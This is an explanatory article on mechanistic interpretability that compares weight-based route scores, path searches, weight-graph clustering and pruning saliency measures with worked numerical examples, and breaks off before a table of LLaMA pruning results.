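# Reading Reasoning Routes from Neural Network Weights

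## Weights, routes and what it would mean for a route to explain a model

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made up of many small steps of the same kind. It takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, and returns another list, such as a score for each animal the photograph might show. The steps depend on numbers set by a training program, which starts them at random values, compares the network's output with the desired output on many examples, and adjusts each number slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Most of these numbers are weights, which set how strongly one unit of the network influences another.

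Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out, from a network's insides, how it arrives at its output. One way to think about this, given in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), is that training produces parameters (the weights and a few other learned numbers) that implement an algorithm nobody designed. An obvious way to look for that algorithm is to follow the largest weights from input to output, but whether the resulting chain is the model's method depends on how networks compute.

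### Units, layers and transformers

A unit, or neuron, multiplies each of its inputs by a weight and adds up the products. It then adds a bias, a learned number that doesn't depend on the input, and passes the total through a fixed non-linear function. A common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The result is the unit's activation. Inputs with positive weights excite the unit, while those with negative weights inhibit it. For example, if a ReLU unit has weights 2 and −4 and a bias of −1, inputs of 3 and 1 give 6 − 4 − 1 = 1, so the activation is 1. If the second input rises to 2, the total falls to −3 and the activation is 0.

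Units that work side by side form a layer. The weights between one layer and the next fill a table, the weight matrix, with a row for each sending unit and a column for each receiving unit. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, write two such steps in a row as

ReLU(xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂

where x is the list of inputs, W₁ and W₂ are weight matrices, and b₁ and b₂ are lists of biases. In the original transformer x held 512 numbers and the middle layer had 2,048 units, which makes about a million weights in each matrix. The ReLU matters a good deal here. Without it, anyone could multiply W₁ by W₂ and replace both with a single matrix, and the network would gain nothing from having two.

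The transformer is the standard design for large language models. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. That vector is the start of the residual stream, a running vector that every later layer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel, since all the layers communicate through it and it does no processing of its own.

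Two kinds of layer alternate along the stream, usually with a rescaling step before each.

- An attention layer contains several attention heads, which move information between tokens. A head computes a "query" vector from the current token and compares it with "key" vectors from that token and the earlier ones. It converts the match scores into proportions that sum to one, then adds up a third set of vectors, the "values", in those proportions. In "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", a head can in this way bring information about the chicken to the position of "it".
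- An MLP layer (for multilayer perceptron; Jurafsky and Martin call it the feedforward layer) applies the two-matrix formula above to each token separately.

After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the stream into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. Because each layer adds its output to the stream, we can also multiply one layer's write matrix by a distant layer's read matrix to get a "virtual weight" that links the two directly.

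### Strength, contribution and causal effect

A route is a chain of connections from an input or component to a later component or to the output. Its strength is a score computed from the weights alone, usually their product. If a weight of 0.5 connects an input to a hidden unit, and a weight of 2 connects that unit to an output, the route's strength is 0.5 × 2 = 1. As long as the hidden unit is active, raising the input by 1 raises the output by 1. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) multiplied whole weight matrices in the same way for InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. They called the products "expanded weights", and ignored each non-linear step or replaced it with the closest linear one.

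A route's contribution is what it adds to a later value on one particular input. Suppose the hidden unit has a bias of zero and a ReLU. The route's strength is 1 for both of the following inputs, but its contribution differs. An input of 4 gives the unit an activation of 2, and the route adds 4 to the output. An input of −4 gives a total of −2, which the ReLU turns into zero, so the route adds nothing.

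Causal effect is the change in the model's output when someone alters or removes a weight, a component or a route. Suppose the output in the example is the logit for "cat", only this route feeds it, and "dog" is the only other candidate. The input is 4, so the route contributes 4. If "dog" also has a logit of 4, each word has a probability of 50%, and removing the route cuts "cat" to about 2%. If "dog" has a logit of 10, "cat" starts at about 0.25%, and removing the route cuts it to nearly zero. The route's strength and contribution are the same in both cases, but its effect on the probability of "cat" is about 48 percentage points in the first and about 0.24 in the second.

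Only the strength is available without running the model. To find a contribution, someone has to run the model on an input and record the activations along the way. A causal effect normally takes a comparison of two runs, one with the part in place and one without it, and a claim about its usual effect takes many inputs. (Researchers often estimate effects by calculus to save computing time, but the estimates still need activations from real inputs.)

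Strength and contribution coincide in a special case, the transformer with no layers that Elhage and colleagues begin with. It sends a token's vector straight to the unembedding. Because there is no ReLU in between and a token is either present or absent, the product of the embedding and unembedding matrices gives exactly what each token adds to each logit whenever it occurs. Larger transformers still have this direct path, and it often seems to hold plain facts about word pairs, such as that "Obama" tends to follow "Barack". Even on this path, the effect on the probability of "Obama" depends on the other logits, which vary with the text.

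Strength can also understate how much an input affects the output. Suppose an input x feeds two hidden units, one with a weight of 1 and the other with a weight of −1, and both feed the output with a weight of 1. The routes have strengths of 1 and −1, which sum to zero, so the input appears to have no connection with the output. But with ReLU units and no biases, the output is the absolute value of x, so inputs of 3 and −3 both give 3. The routes don't cancel because they are never active on the same input. Voss and colleagues found the same problem in InceptionV1 units that detect object boundaries. Fine texture two layers back excites these units in some contexts and inhibits them in others. These effects cancel in the expanded weights, so the units appear to have no connection with texture, although it influences them strongly.

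### Why read weights at all

If people want to know causal effects, and weights alone do not give them, then reading weights needs a justification. The usual one is coverage, since a record of activations describes the model on the inputs somebody tried, whereas the weights are the same on every input. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a study of a one-layer transformer, describes weights as the most natural parts for a global description because they give the direct effect of one unit on another in every context where both appear. Sharkey and colleagues draw a related distinction between explaining why a model made one particular decision, the aim of much earlier work, and explaining how it solves a whole class of problems, the aim of mechanistic work. Their review counts a model's decision-making as understood when knowledge of the mechanism lets people predict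 its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or reach some other practical goal.

Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, gives the fullest version of the argument. The space of possible inputs grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions, so no practical sample can cover it. One response is to study the neighbourhood of a single input, which is roughly what saliency maps do when they mark the pixels that mattered most to a decision, but this leaves the rest of the space unexplored. The parameters, by contrast, are a finite description of the whole function. Olah considers the objection that only realistic inputs matter and that these occupy a much smaller region. He agrees that the region is smaller but thinks it is still far too large to sample, since an arbitrary object could enter any photograph from any side.

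This rests on a comparison with software that goes back to the Circuits project, a series of articles from 2020 and 2021 in which researchers, many of them at OpenAI, analyzed vision models unit by unit. Voss and colleagues liken a trained network to a large compiled program of which only the machine instructions survive, and the weights to those instructions. Programmers do reverse engineer such programs, including very large ones, without testing every input. Olah extends the comparison by likening the network's architecture to the processor that runs the program, and the activations to the program's memory.

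An instruction such as y = x + 5 means little to a reader who does not know what x and y stand for. Olah argues that a weight, similarly, makes sense only to someone who already understands the activations at both of its ends. In practice, researchers learn what a unit responds to largely by feeding the network inputs, so reading weights depends more on data than the case for coverage suggests. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, goes further and treats every mechanistic explanation as relative to a behaviour and to a distribution of examples. That seems right, but it only partly weakens Olah's argument, because a weight has the same value on every input even though how much it matters depends on which inputs the network receives.

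### Features, circuits and faithful explanations

The ends of a route stand for features. A feature is a direction in a network's activations that represents one recognisable property of the input. Sometimes the direction is a single unit. For example, *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the opening article of the Circuits project, describes units in InceptionV1 that respond to curves at a particular angle. Olah later called defining features by recognisable properties unsatisfactory, because it leaves out any feature that people don't understand.

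A single unit is often not enough because of superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap. InceptionV1 has a unit that detects cars, and in the next layer the car feature is spread over several units that seem mainly to detect dogs. This works as long as cars and dogs seldom appear together. Many features can overlap in this way because a space of n dimensions has only n directions at right angles to one another but exponentially many that are nearly so. Superposition makes routes much harder to trace. If a unit with five meanings feeds another unit with five meanings, one weight stands for 25 connections. Some of the links between overlapping features may serve no purpose, and these are called interference weights. Superposition is still partly a conjecture. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of the language model Claude 3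 Sonnet whose text dates from 2024, calls the theory useful in practice but says it "still isn't that tested".

A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections claimed to carry out a given behaviour. It usually joins several routes. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) describes the aim of circuit analysis as finding the smallest subnetwork responsible for the behaviour.

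Ablation means removing part of a network, for instance by setting it to zero, and measuring what changes. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) uses it to test whether a circuit is sufficient and necessary for a behaviour. The circuit is sufficient if the behaviour survives removing everything outside it, and necessary if deleting the circuit's own connections makes the behaviour fail. A weakness of ablation is that it may put the network in a state that no ordinary input would produce.

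An explanation is faithful if it matches the computation the model performs, and not only the model's output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a persuasive but false account of how the model reached it. They suggest that an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst combination. They also treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out.

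A strong route easily makes a plausible explanation, since it is computed directly from the model's weights and anyone can check the multiplication. When a strong route is also faithful, meaning that it shows how the model solves a task, is still an open question. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues proposed that someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when they edit its weights. This standard suits routes just as well.

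## How routes are scored and extracted from connection strengths

A trained network forms a weighted graph, with a node for each unit and an edge for each weight. Researchers scored and searched such graphs well before transformers existed. Much of the early work came from fields like ecology, where people fitted small networks to measurements and wanted to know which measurements the predictions depended on.

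One option is to draw the graph as a neural interpretation diagram, in which the thickness of each line shows the size of a weight and the shading shows its sign. *Construction of a Robust Cofactor Self-Sufficient Bienzyme Biocatalytic System for Dye Decolorization*, a study of enzymes that break down dyes, uses one. These diagrams become hard to read with more than a few dozen weights, so most methods compute a score or cut the graph down.

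### Two scores for the importance of an input

Garson published the best-known score in 1991, for networks with one hidden layer. For each hidden unit, the algorithm takes the absolute values of the incoming weights and divides each by their total, which gives every input a share of that unit. It multiplies the shares by the absolute value of the unit's weight to the output. Finally, it adds up each input's results over all hidden units and rescales them so that the inputs' scores sum to one:

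Gᵢ = Qᵢ / Σₘ Qₘ, with Qᵢ = Σⱼ |cⱼ| × |wᵢⱼ| / Σₘ |wₘⱼ|

Here wᵢⱼ is the weight from input i to hidden unit j, and cⱼ is the weight from that unit to the output.

Published versions of the formula differ. The one above appears in *Prediction of phenolic compounds and glucose content from dilute inorganic acid pretreatment*, a study of plant material treated with acid. Mendez, Broadhurst and Reinke (2020), in *Migrating from partial least squares discriminant analysis to artificial neural networks*, multiply each incoming weight by the outgoing weight before calculating each input's share. The outgoing weight then appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels, which can change the result a lot. Suppose one hidden unit has weights of 9 and 1 from inputs A and B and an outgoing weight of 0.01, while another has weights of 1 and 9 and an outgoing weight of 10. The formula that keeps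 the outgoing weights gives B about 90% of the importance. The version in which they cancel gives A and B half each, although the unit with the larger weight from A has almost no influence on the output.

Olden's connection-weight method, which Mendez and colleagues credit to Olden and Jackson (2002), keeps the signs:

Oᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ × cⱼ

Each term is the strength of one route from the input to the output, so the score is the total strength of all the routes. The method also works with several hidden layers, where it amounts to multiplying all the weight matrices together. According to R Documentation's *Variable importance using connection weights*, the manual page for a software version of the method, users should compare only the relative size and sign of the scores, and only within one network.

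The two methods can rank the same inputs in opposite orders. Take a network with no biases in which input x1 feeds hidden unit h1 with a weight of 2 and hidden unit h2 with a weight of −2. Input x2 feeds both hidden units with a weight of 1, and both hidden units feed the output with a weight of 1. Garson's algorithm gives x1 a share of 2/(2 + 1) in each hidden unit, so x1 gets two thirds of the importance and x2 gets one third. Olden's method gives x1 a score of 2 × 1 + (−2) × 1 = 0 and x2 a score of 1 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 2.

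If the hidden units are linear, Olden's method is right. The output is (2x1 + x2) + (−2x1 + x2) = 2x2, and x1 has no effect on it. But if the hidden units use ReLU and x2 is 0, the output is 2|x1|, and the score of zero hides a real influence, as in the earlier absolute-value example. For other values of x2, the answer depends on where the inputs lie:

- If x2 is above 2|x1|, both hidden units are active and the output is 2x2. Olden's score is right again, even with ReLU.
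- If x2 is between −2|x1| and 2|x1|, only one hidden unit is active and the output is 2|x1| + x2. A small change in x1 moves the output twice as far as the same change in x2, which matches Garson's two thirds and one third.
- If x2 is below −2|x1|, neither hidden unit is active, the output is 0, and small changes in the inputs have no effect.

Neither score is therefore right for the whole network, and the choice between them depends on which inputs it usually receives.

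### The simulation comparison of 2004

Olden, Joy and Death (2004), in *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance*, compared the connection-weight method with Garson's algorithm and other methods common in ecology. An earlier review had compared eight methods on a real dataset, for which nobody knew the true importance of the variables. Olden and colleagues generated their data by Monte Carlo simulation, drawing random values from relationships they had set themselves, so they could check how closely each method's ranking of the variables matched the true ranking.

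The connection-weight method's rankings had an average similarity of 0.92 to the true ranking. The other methods scored between 0.28 and 0.74, and Garson's algorithm, the one ecologists used most, scored lowest. Only the connection-weight method consistently ranked all the variables correctly, while the others identified the first few important variables at best.

This is good evidence for keeping the signs, but it doesn't show that the score describes the network. The true ranking came from the simulated data, so a method could do well by identifying which variables mattered in the data without showing how the network combined them. The winning method could still give a score of zero to a variable like x1 above, which raises the output whether it increases or decreases from zero.

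Mendez and colleagues give a reason why the signed sum often works. In a network with linear units, it equals the coefficients of the linear regression to which the whole network reduces. They also applied it to networks with logistic units, which squash their totals into the range from 0 to 1, on two datasets of metabolites (small molecules in biological samples). It picked out metabolites similar to those found by a standard linear technique. We would expect this agreement if the networks were close to linear on these data, so it is much weaker evidence that the signed sum works in strongly non-linear networks.

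Garson's algorithm is still in use. *Prediction of thermodynamic properties of aqueous carbohydrates solution* (2025) uses it to rank the inputs of a model of sugar solutions, and *Modeling the relationship between residents’ happiness and human settlement quality* (2026) applies it to a model of how people's surroundings affect their happiness. The two papers print different formulas. One keeps the signs of the output weights and the other contains squared weights, so the meaning of a reported "Garson importance" depends on how the researchers computed it.

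### Thresholds and strongest paths

Both scores give one number per input and don't identify individual routes. Extracting routes requires either pruning the graph or searching it. The quickest way to prune is to delete every edge whose absolute weight is below a threshold, then trace the routes that remain. However, this can delete strong routes and keep weak ones, because the threshold applies to each edge separately, while a route's strength is the product of its weights. With a threshold of 0.1, a route with weights of 10 and 0.05 is deleted despite its strength of 0.5, while a route with two weights of 0.3 is kept despite its strength of only 0.09. A single threshold can also delete an entire layer if all its weights are small, so a separate threshold for each layer is usually safer.

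A direct search for the strongest route avoids the problem with products. Path-finding algorithms normally add up lengths, and logarithms turn a product into a sum. If each edge has a length of −log|w|, the shortest path is the one with the largest product in absolute value. In the earlier example, the lengths are about −2.3 and 3.0 for the first route, which add up to 0.7, and 1.2 and 1.2 for the second, which add up to 2.4. Weights above 1 have negative lengths, which can make Dijkstra's algorithm, the standard shortest-path method, return the wrong path. But the networks discussed here have no loops, so a simpler search works. It goes through the layers in order and stores, for each unit, the largest product that reaches it and the previous unit on that path. Tracing the stored units back from the output gives the route. Its sign is negative if it contains an odd number of negative weights.

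The search needs to look at each weight only once, whereas listing every route is usually impractical. If a network has L hidden layers of n units each, every input has nᴸ routes to every output, because a route can pass through any of the n units in each layer. For example, a digit classifier with 784 input pixels, four hidden layers of 256 units and ten outputs has about 400,000 weights. It has 256⁴ (about 4.3 billion) routes from each pixel to each output, or about 34 trillion in total. Deleting 90% of the weights evenly in every layer would still leave roughly 340 million routes.

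With so many routes, the strongest one may account for very little of the total. Suppose 256 routes connect an input to an output, one with a strength of 1 and the others with a strength of 0.05 each. The weak routes add up to 12.75, so the strongest makes up about 7% of the sum. Multiplying the weight matrices gives the whole sum without listing each route, but this is Olden's score again, so routes with opposite signs can cancel.

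Thresholds and searches also need a rule for what counts as strong enough. *Understanding the Mechanisms Modelled by Artificial Neural Networks* (Kingston et al., 2003) describes a test by Olden and Jackson that uses randomisation to find connections whose weights don't significantly influence the output. The general idea is to compare a score with scores from networks that had nothing to learn, for instance because the answers in their training data were shuffled. A strong route that appears just as often in those networks isn't evidence of what the original network learned.

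Mozer and Smolensky (1988), in *Skeletonization*, had already judged which units matter by estimating their causal effect on the network's error, rather than by the size of weights. They defined a unit's relevance as the network's error without the unit minus its error with the unit. To avoid a separate run for every unit, they multiplied each unit's output by a hypothetical coefficient, where 1 leaves the unit unchanged and 0 removes it, and estimated relevance from the derivative of the error with respect to that coefficient.

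### Reading rules from weights

Other researchers tried to turn the weights into if-then rules. This works best when a unit's inputs are all close to 0 or 1, because whether the unit switches on then depends mainly on whether enough of the right inputs are on. The obvious procedure is to list every set of inputs that is enough to switch the unit on and write a rule for each, but the list quickly gets long. If any five of ten equally weighted inputs are enough, the list includes 252 sets of five.

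Towell and Shavlik (1993) shortened the list with rules of the form "if at least M of these N conditions hold". A program called KBANN first translated hand-written rules about a subject into a network's units and weights, and training on examples then adjusted the weights. To extract rules from the trained network, their method groups each unit's incoming weights by size and replaces each weight with its group's average. It then deletes the groups that can't affect whether the unit switches on, retrains the biases with the weights fixed, and writes what is left as a rule.

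Suppose a unit has a bias of −10, three weights of 5.9, 6.0 and 6.1, and two small weights of 0.4 and −0.3. With one of the three main inputs on, the total is at most −3.5. With two on, it is at least 1.6. The small weights never change the sign of the total, so the rule is "at least two of these three".

Towell and Shavlik found that the extracted rules classified new examples at least as well as the networks they came from. But rules that do better than the network must disagree with it on some examples, so their accuracy doesn't show that they describe it faithfully.

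Alexander and Mozer (1994), in *Template-Based Algorithms for Connectionist Rule Extraction*, work out which patterns of weights would implement a given symbolic expression, use these patterns as templates, and look for the template that best matches a unit's actual weights. A template for "at least two of three", for example, has three equal weights, zeros elsewhere, and a bias of −1.5 times the shared weight. Kingston and colleagues warn that such rules reflect the real process only if training has found the best possible weights. A rule can correctly describe a poorly trained network and still be wrong about the process the network models.

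### Clusters in the weight graph

A network may also contain groups of units that work together on part of a task. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, looked for such groups in image classifiers using only the weights. They treated the absolute value of each weight as the strength of an edge and divided the units into clusters with strong connections inside and weak ones between. Their measure of success was the normalized cut, or n-cut, which *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) had already used on networks with most of their weights removed:

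n-cut = Σᵢ W(Xᵢ, rest) / vol(Xᵢ)

W(Xᵢ, rest) is the total strength of the edges that leave cluster Xᵢ. The volume, vol(Xᵢ), is the sum of the strengths of all edges at each unit in the cluster, so edges inside the cluster count twice. A lower n-cut means a cleaner division. Dividing the n-cut by the number of clusters gives roughly the share of edge strength that crosses a typical cluster's boundary.

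Finding the best division of a large graph is impractical, so Filan and colleagues used an approximate method, spectral clustering. It uses eigenvectors of a matrix built from the edge strengths to give each unit coordinates, which tends to place strongly connected units close together. A standard clustering algorithm then groups nearby units. Because any mixture of large and small weights can produce some clusters by chance, the researchers also shuffled the weights within each layer and repeated the analysis.

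In one set of experiments, ten MLPs were trained to recognise handwritten digits, using dropout (which randomly switches off units during training) and pruning (which removes small weights as training continues). With ten clusters, the average n-cut was 6.69, compared with 7.42 for shuffled networks, and every network had a lower n-cut than all 320 of its shuffles. The difference is statistically clear, but the clusters are far from separate. About 67% of a typical cluster's edge strength still crosses its boundary, compared with 74% after shuffling.

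The result also depends on the network and its training. Large classifiers trained on ImageNet, a big collection of labelled photographs, were reliably more clusterable than 99 of 100 shuffled versions. Medium-sized networks trained on smaller photographs typically were not, unless training included both dropout and pruning. When Filan and colleagues divided the digit classifiers into only two clusters, the difference from shuffled networks wasn't statistically significant.

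Filan and colleagues also tested whether clusters come from separate computations. They trained networks on images of two digits side by side. In one version the digits matched, and in the other they were chosen at random and the correct answer was the last digit of their sum, which should encourage a network to process each half separately. Compared with shuffled versions of themselves, networks trained on the second task were more clusterable than those trained on matching digits, but their n-cuts weren't lower, so the results only partly support the idea.

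### Testing clusters by ablation

In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) tested whether removing the clusters affects the network's accuracy. They split each cluster by layer, set all the weights into and out of the resulting group to zero, and measured how far accuracy fell. They compared each group with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer, because a large fall might otherwise only mean that the group was large or that the layer was important.

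They report two statistics. The Fisher statistic is high when unusually many groups rank near the top among their random counterparts. By chance, it would be about 0.98. The average effect compares the groups with random ones on a scale from 0 to 2, where 1 means equally important. The results for clusters found from the weights of the whole network were as follows.

| Network and training images | Fisher statistic | Average effect |
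|---|---|---|
| MLP, handwritten digits | 2.13 | 1.123 |
| Small convolutional network, handwritten digits | 1.29 | 0.837 |
| VGG, small photographs | 1.50 | 0.682 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 2.54 | 1.205 |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 1.42 | 0.926 |

In all five networks, more clusters ranked as highly important than chance would predict, but in three networks the clusters' average effect was below that of random groups. Weight clustering therefore finds some very important clusters and many unimportant ones, so someone who picks a cluster without testing it could easily pick an unimportant one.

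Hod and colleagues also tested whether the units in a group have something in common. If a group specialized in particular classes, such as the digit 7, removing it should harm those classes more than others. But removing a group usually spread the damage more evenly across classes than removing a random group did. A single artificial image could usually activate all the units in a group more strongly than the units in a random group, so the groups may respond to shared visual properties rather than to whole classes.

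Hod and colleagues found no clear difference in the Fisher statistics between clusters based on weights and clusters based on activations, which joined units whose activations rose and fell together on real images. This was their most encouraging result for reading weights, because they had some reason to expect the activation-based clusters to be better. Clustering by weights still doesn't identify what a group does or how groups relate. They recommend it for screening, to find parts of a network worth studying, and anyone who wants a route still has to work out how those parts connect.

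### What the methods assume

Scores based on the size of input weights are reliable only when the inputs have comparable scales. Suppose x1 in the two-input example is a length in metres. Recording it in centimetres makes its values a hundred times larger, so the network needs weights of 0.02 and −0.02 instead of 2 and −2 to compute the same function. Garson's share for x1 then falls from two thirds to about 2%. Researchers can largely avoid this by rescaling all the inputs to the same spread before training. Hidden units don't have a natural scale either, which causes similar problems for thresholds and clusters.

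Olden's score and the strongest-path search assume that the network is close to linear, since they multiply weights as if every unit always passed its input on. M-of-N rules instead need units that are either fully on or fully off. Clustering assumes less about how each unit works, but it treats a strong connection, positive or negative, as evidence that units work together. Of these methods, only rule extraction uses the biases.

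Most of the methods also assume that individual units are meaningful parts of the computation. In the linear version of the two-input example, we could replace h1 and h2 with one unit equal to their sum and another equal to their difference. The sum is 2x2 and has an output weight of 1, while the difference is 4x1 and has an output weight of 0. The network still computes 2x2, and Olden's scores stay the same. But the routes change, and Garson's score for x1, in the version that keeps the output weights, drops from two thirds to zero.

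ReLU networks don't allow such free replacement, because the ReLU acts on each unit separately. This gives the units a special role, but a unit can still have more than one meaning, as with the overlapping car and dog features in InceptionV1. KBANN's units had meanings from the start because people wrote the original rules, but most networks don't come with such labels.

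## Why a large weight can have a small effect

Consider a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, which always lie between 0 and 1:

h1 = ReLU(4x1 − 5)

h2 = ReLU(0.5x2)

y = 3h1 + h2

The route from x1 through h1 has a strength of 4 × 3 = 12, and the route from x2 through h2 has a strength of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Olden's method and the strongest-path search would both rank x1 far above x2. But 4x1 − 5 is never more than −1, so h1 is always zero. The output is therefore 0.5x2, and x1 has no effect on it.

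The cause here is a bias, which both methods ignore. But strength can also fail to match effect in networks without biases, partly because the size of a weight is somewhat arbitrary.

### Rescaling a unit and changing the basis

We can multiply a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by any positive number c and divide its outgoing weights by c without changing the function the network computes, because ReLU(cz) = c × ReLU(z). With c = 100, h2 becomes ReLU(50x2) and its outgoing weight drops from 1 to 0.01. The output is still 0.5x2, but the working route now contains both the largest and the smallest weight in the network. A threshold of 0.1 would keep this route before the change but delete it afterwards.

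The product of the weights along a complete route from input to output stays the same, since 50 × 0.01 is still 0.5. Neyshabur, Salakhutdinov and Srebro (2015), in *Path-SGD*, collect these products in a "path vector" with one entry for every route. The size of this vector is the path norm:

φₚ = (Σ |product of the weights along a route|ᵖ)^(1/p)

The path norm sums over all routes, but one pass through the layers can compute it. With p = 1, the path norm of the example is 12 + 0.5 = 12.5, however we scale the hidden units. But 12 of the 12.5 comes from the route that never carries any signal, so a score can be unaffected by rescaling and still be a poor measure of effect.

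The change also leaves Olden's score the same, because that score is a sum of products along complete routes. In the version of Garson's score that keeps the outgoing weights, x1's share of the importance rises from 75% to 99.7%. The strength of a chain that starts or ends at a hidden unit changes too, so comparing such chains across units makes little sense without first fixing a scale. Causal effects don't change, because deleting the weight of 50 has exactly the same effect as deleting the weight of 0.5 did.

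Scale does matter during training. Neyshabur and colleagues found that ordinary gradient descent did much worse when started from randomly rescaled copies of balanced networks than from the originals, although each copy initially computed the same function as its original. Their training method, which measures changes in the weights by the path norm, gave the same results from both.

Where part of a network is linear, we can also replace its units with mixtures of them, as in the earlier example with a sum and a difference. This can make strong routes disappear. Suppose an input feeds two linear units with weights of 3 and 4, and these feed an output with weights of 4 and −3, so the two routes have strengths of 12 and −12. We replace the units with two mixtures: 0.6 times the first plus 0.8 times the second, and −0.8 times the first plus 0.6 times the second. The input now feeds the new units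 with weights of 5 and 0, and they feed the output with weights of 0 and −5. Both routes now have a strength of zero, although the network still computes the same function.

A transformer's residual stream has no ReLU to rule out such mixtures. Engineers use this freedom to make models easier to store with fewer bits per number, which is hard when a few values are very large. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes methods that rotate the activations to reduce outliers, and SmoothQuant, which moves large values from the activations into the weights without changing the result. A large entry in a matrix that reads from the stream may therefore reflect the choice of coordinates.

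### When a signal stops, cancels or goes unused

Whether h1 stays closed depends on the inputs. If x1 were 2, h1 would be 3 and its route would add 9 to the output. Ablating h1 on inputs between 0 and 1 has no effect, but that result doesn't hold for larger inputs.

A gate may also open only rarely. If h1 had a bias of −3.8, it would be active only when x1 is above 0.95. Its route could then add up to 0.6 to the output, slightly more than the 0.5 that the route through h2 can add. But if both inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the first route adds 0.015 on average and the second adds 0.25. Ranking the inputs by average contribution therefore puts x2 far ahead, while ranking them by largest possible contribution puts x1 first. A route's effect can also be small because its input is small. For example, a route with a strength of 12 adds at most 0.12 if its input never exceeds 0.01.

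Adding two units, h3 and h4, to the original network creates two new routes from x2. Both units compute ReLU(2x2), and they feed the output with weights of 3 and −3, so the routes have strengths of 6 and −6. The output is still 0.5x2, because the new routes always cancel. Removing h3 alone changes the output to −5.5x2, and removing h4 alone changes it to 6.5x2, but removing both changes nothing. Whether the units seem vital or irrelevant therefore depends on whether they are ablated one at a time or together. Ablation is even harder to interpret in trained networks, where later layers sometimes make up for a missing part.

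A route's output may also have no effect on later steps. If the next unit computes ReLU(y − 1), the result is always zero, because y never exceeds 0.5. Similarly, a route that raises every token's logit by 5 does not change the softmax probabilities.

### Estimating the effect of deleting a weight

Much of the evidence on size and effect comes from pruning, where people want to delete as many weights as possible while doing little harm. Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, wanted to move beyond the assumption that "magnitude equals saliency", where the saliency of a weight is the change in training error when someone deletes it. Like Mozer and Smolensky, they estimated this change instead of running the network again for each deletion:

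sₖ = ½ × hₖₖ × wₖ²

Here wₖ is the weight and hₖₖ is the curvature, the second derivative of the error with respect to that weight. The curvature is high if the error rises steeply as the weight moves away from its trained value. The weight is squared because deleting it moves it to zero.

The formula relies on three approximations: that training has reached a minimum, so small changes in a weight don't reduce the error; that the error is close to a quadratic function of the weights; and that deleting several weights raises the error by the sum of the increases from deleting each one alone. If the error also had the same curvature with respect to every weight, ranking the weights by saliency would be the same as ranking them by size. Le Cun and colleagues therefore call deleting the smallest weights a reasonable first strategy when other things are equal.

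In the original two-route example, the weights differ in curvature. Suppose the target is 0.5x2, the error is the average squared difference from the target, and the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The weights of 4 and 3 have zero curvature, so their saliency is zero. The weight of 0.5 has a curvature of 2/3, which gives a saliency of ½ × 2/3 × 0.25 = 1/12. The outgoing weight of 1 has a lower curvature, 1/6, but the same saliency, because deleting either weight cuts the same route. Rescaling also leaves saliency unchanged, because multiplying a weight by 100 multiplies its square by 10,000 and divides its curvature by 10,000.

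Le Cun and colleagues tested the method on a network with 2,578 adjustable parameters that read handwritten digits from postal codes. Deleting parameters in order of saliency raised the error much less than deleting them in order of size. But deleting by size was still far better than deleting at random, which raised the error too much to fit on the same graph.

The predicted increase in error matched the real one until about 800 parameters, or 30%, had been deleted. After that the prediction was no longer accurate, partly because the effect of deleting several weights together was no longer the sum of their separate effects. Adding the effects also fails for the cancelling routes. The outgoing weights of h3 and h4 each have a saliency of 12, so the formula predicts that deleting both will raise the error by 24, but the error doesn't change.

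In *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, Hassibi and Stork (1992) therefore kept the terms that describe how weights interact. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, also adjusts the remaining weights after each deletion. They warn that deleting the smallest weights often removes the wrong ones, since a small weight can be necessary for low error. They compared this approach, Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon on small networks trained to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Only Optimal Brain Surgeon deleted the correct weights every time.

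The size of an effect also depends on how it is measured. When Le Cun and colleagues removed the second-to-last layer of an earlier digit network, halving its parameters, the squared error rose tenfold on the training data and by 50% on new data. Yet the network misclassified slightly fewer new digits than before.

### Adding activations to the score

Computing how every pair of weights interacts is expensive in a model with billions of them. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, use a much cheaper score, called Wanda:

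Sᵢⱼ = |Wᵢⱼ| × ‖Xⱼ‖

Wᵢⱼ is the weight from input j to unit i, and ‖Xⱼ‖ is the size of input j across a sample of text, measured as the square root of the sum of its squared values. Suppose a unit has weights of 1 and 2 on inputs that are typically 100 and 1. Deletion by size removes the weight of 1, which changes the unit's total by about 100. Wanda removes the weight of 2, which changes the total by about 2.

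This matters for language models because their activations vary widely in size. Sun and colleagues report that in models above roughly six billion parameters, a few hidden features have values about 100 times larger than the rest. Their method compares only weights that feed the same unit and removes a fixed share of each unit's input weights. They measured the inputs on 128 passages of text, then removed half the weights in the linear layers of the LLaMA models without retraining. The average accuracy on seven tasks was as follows.

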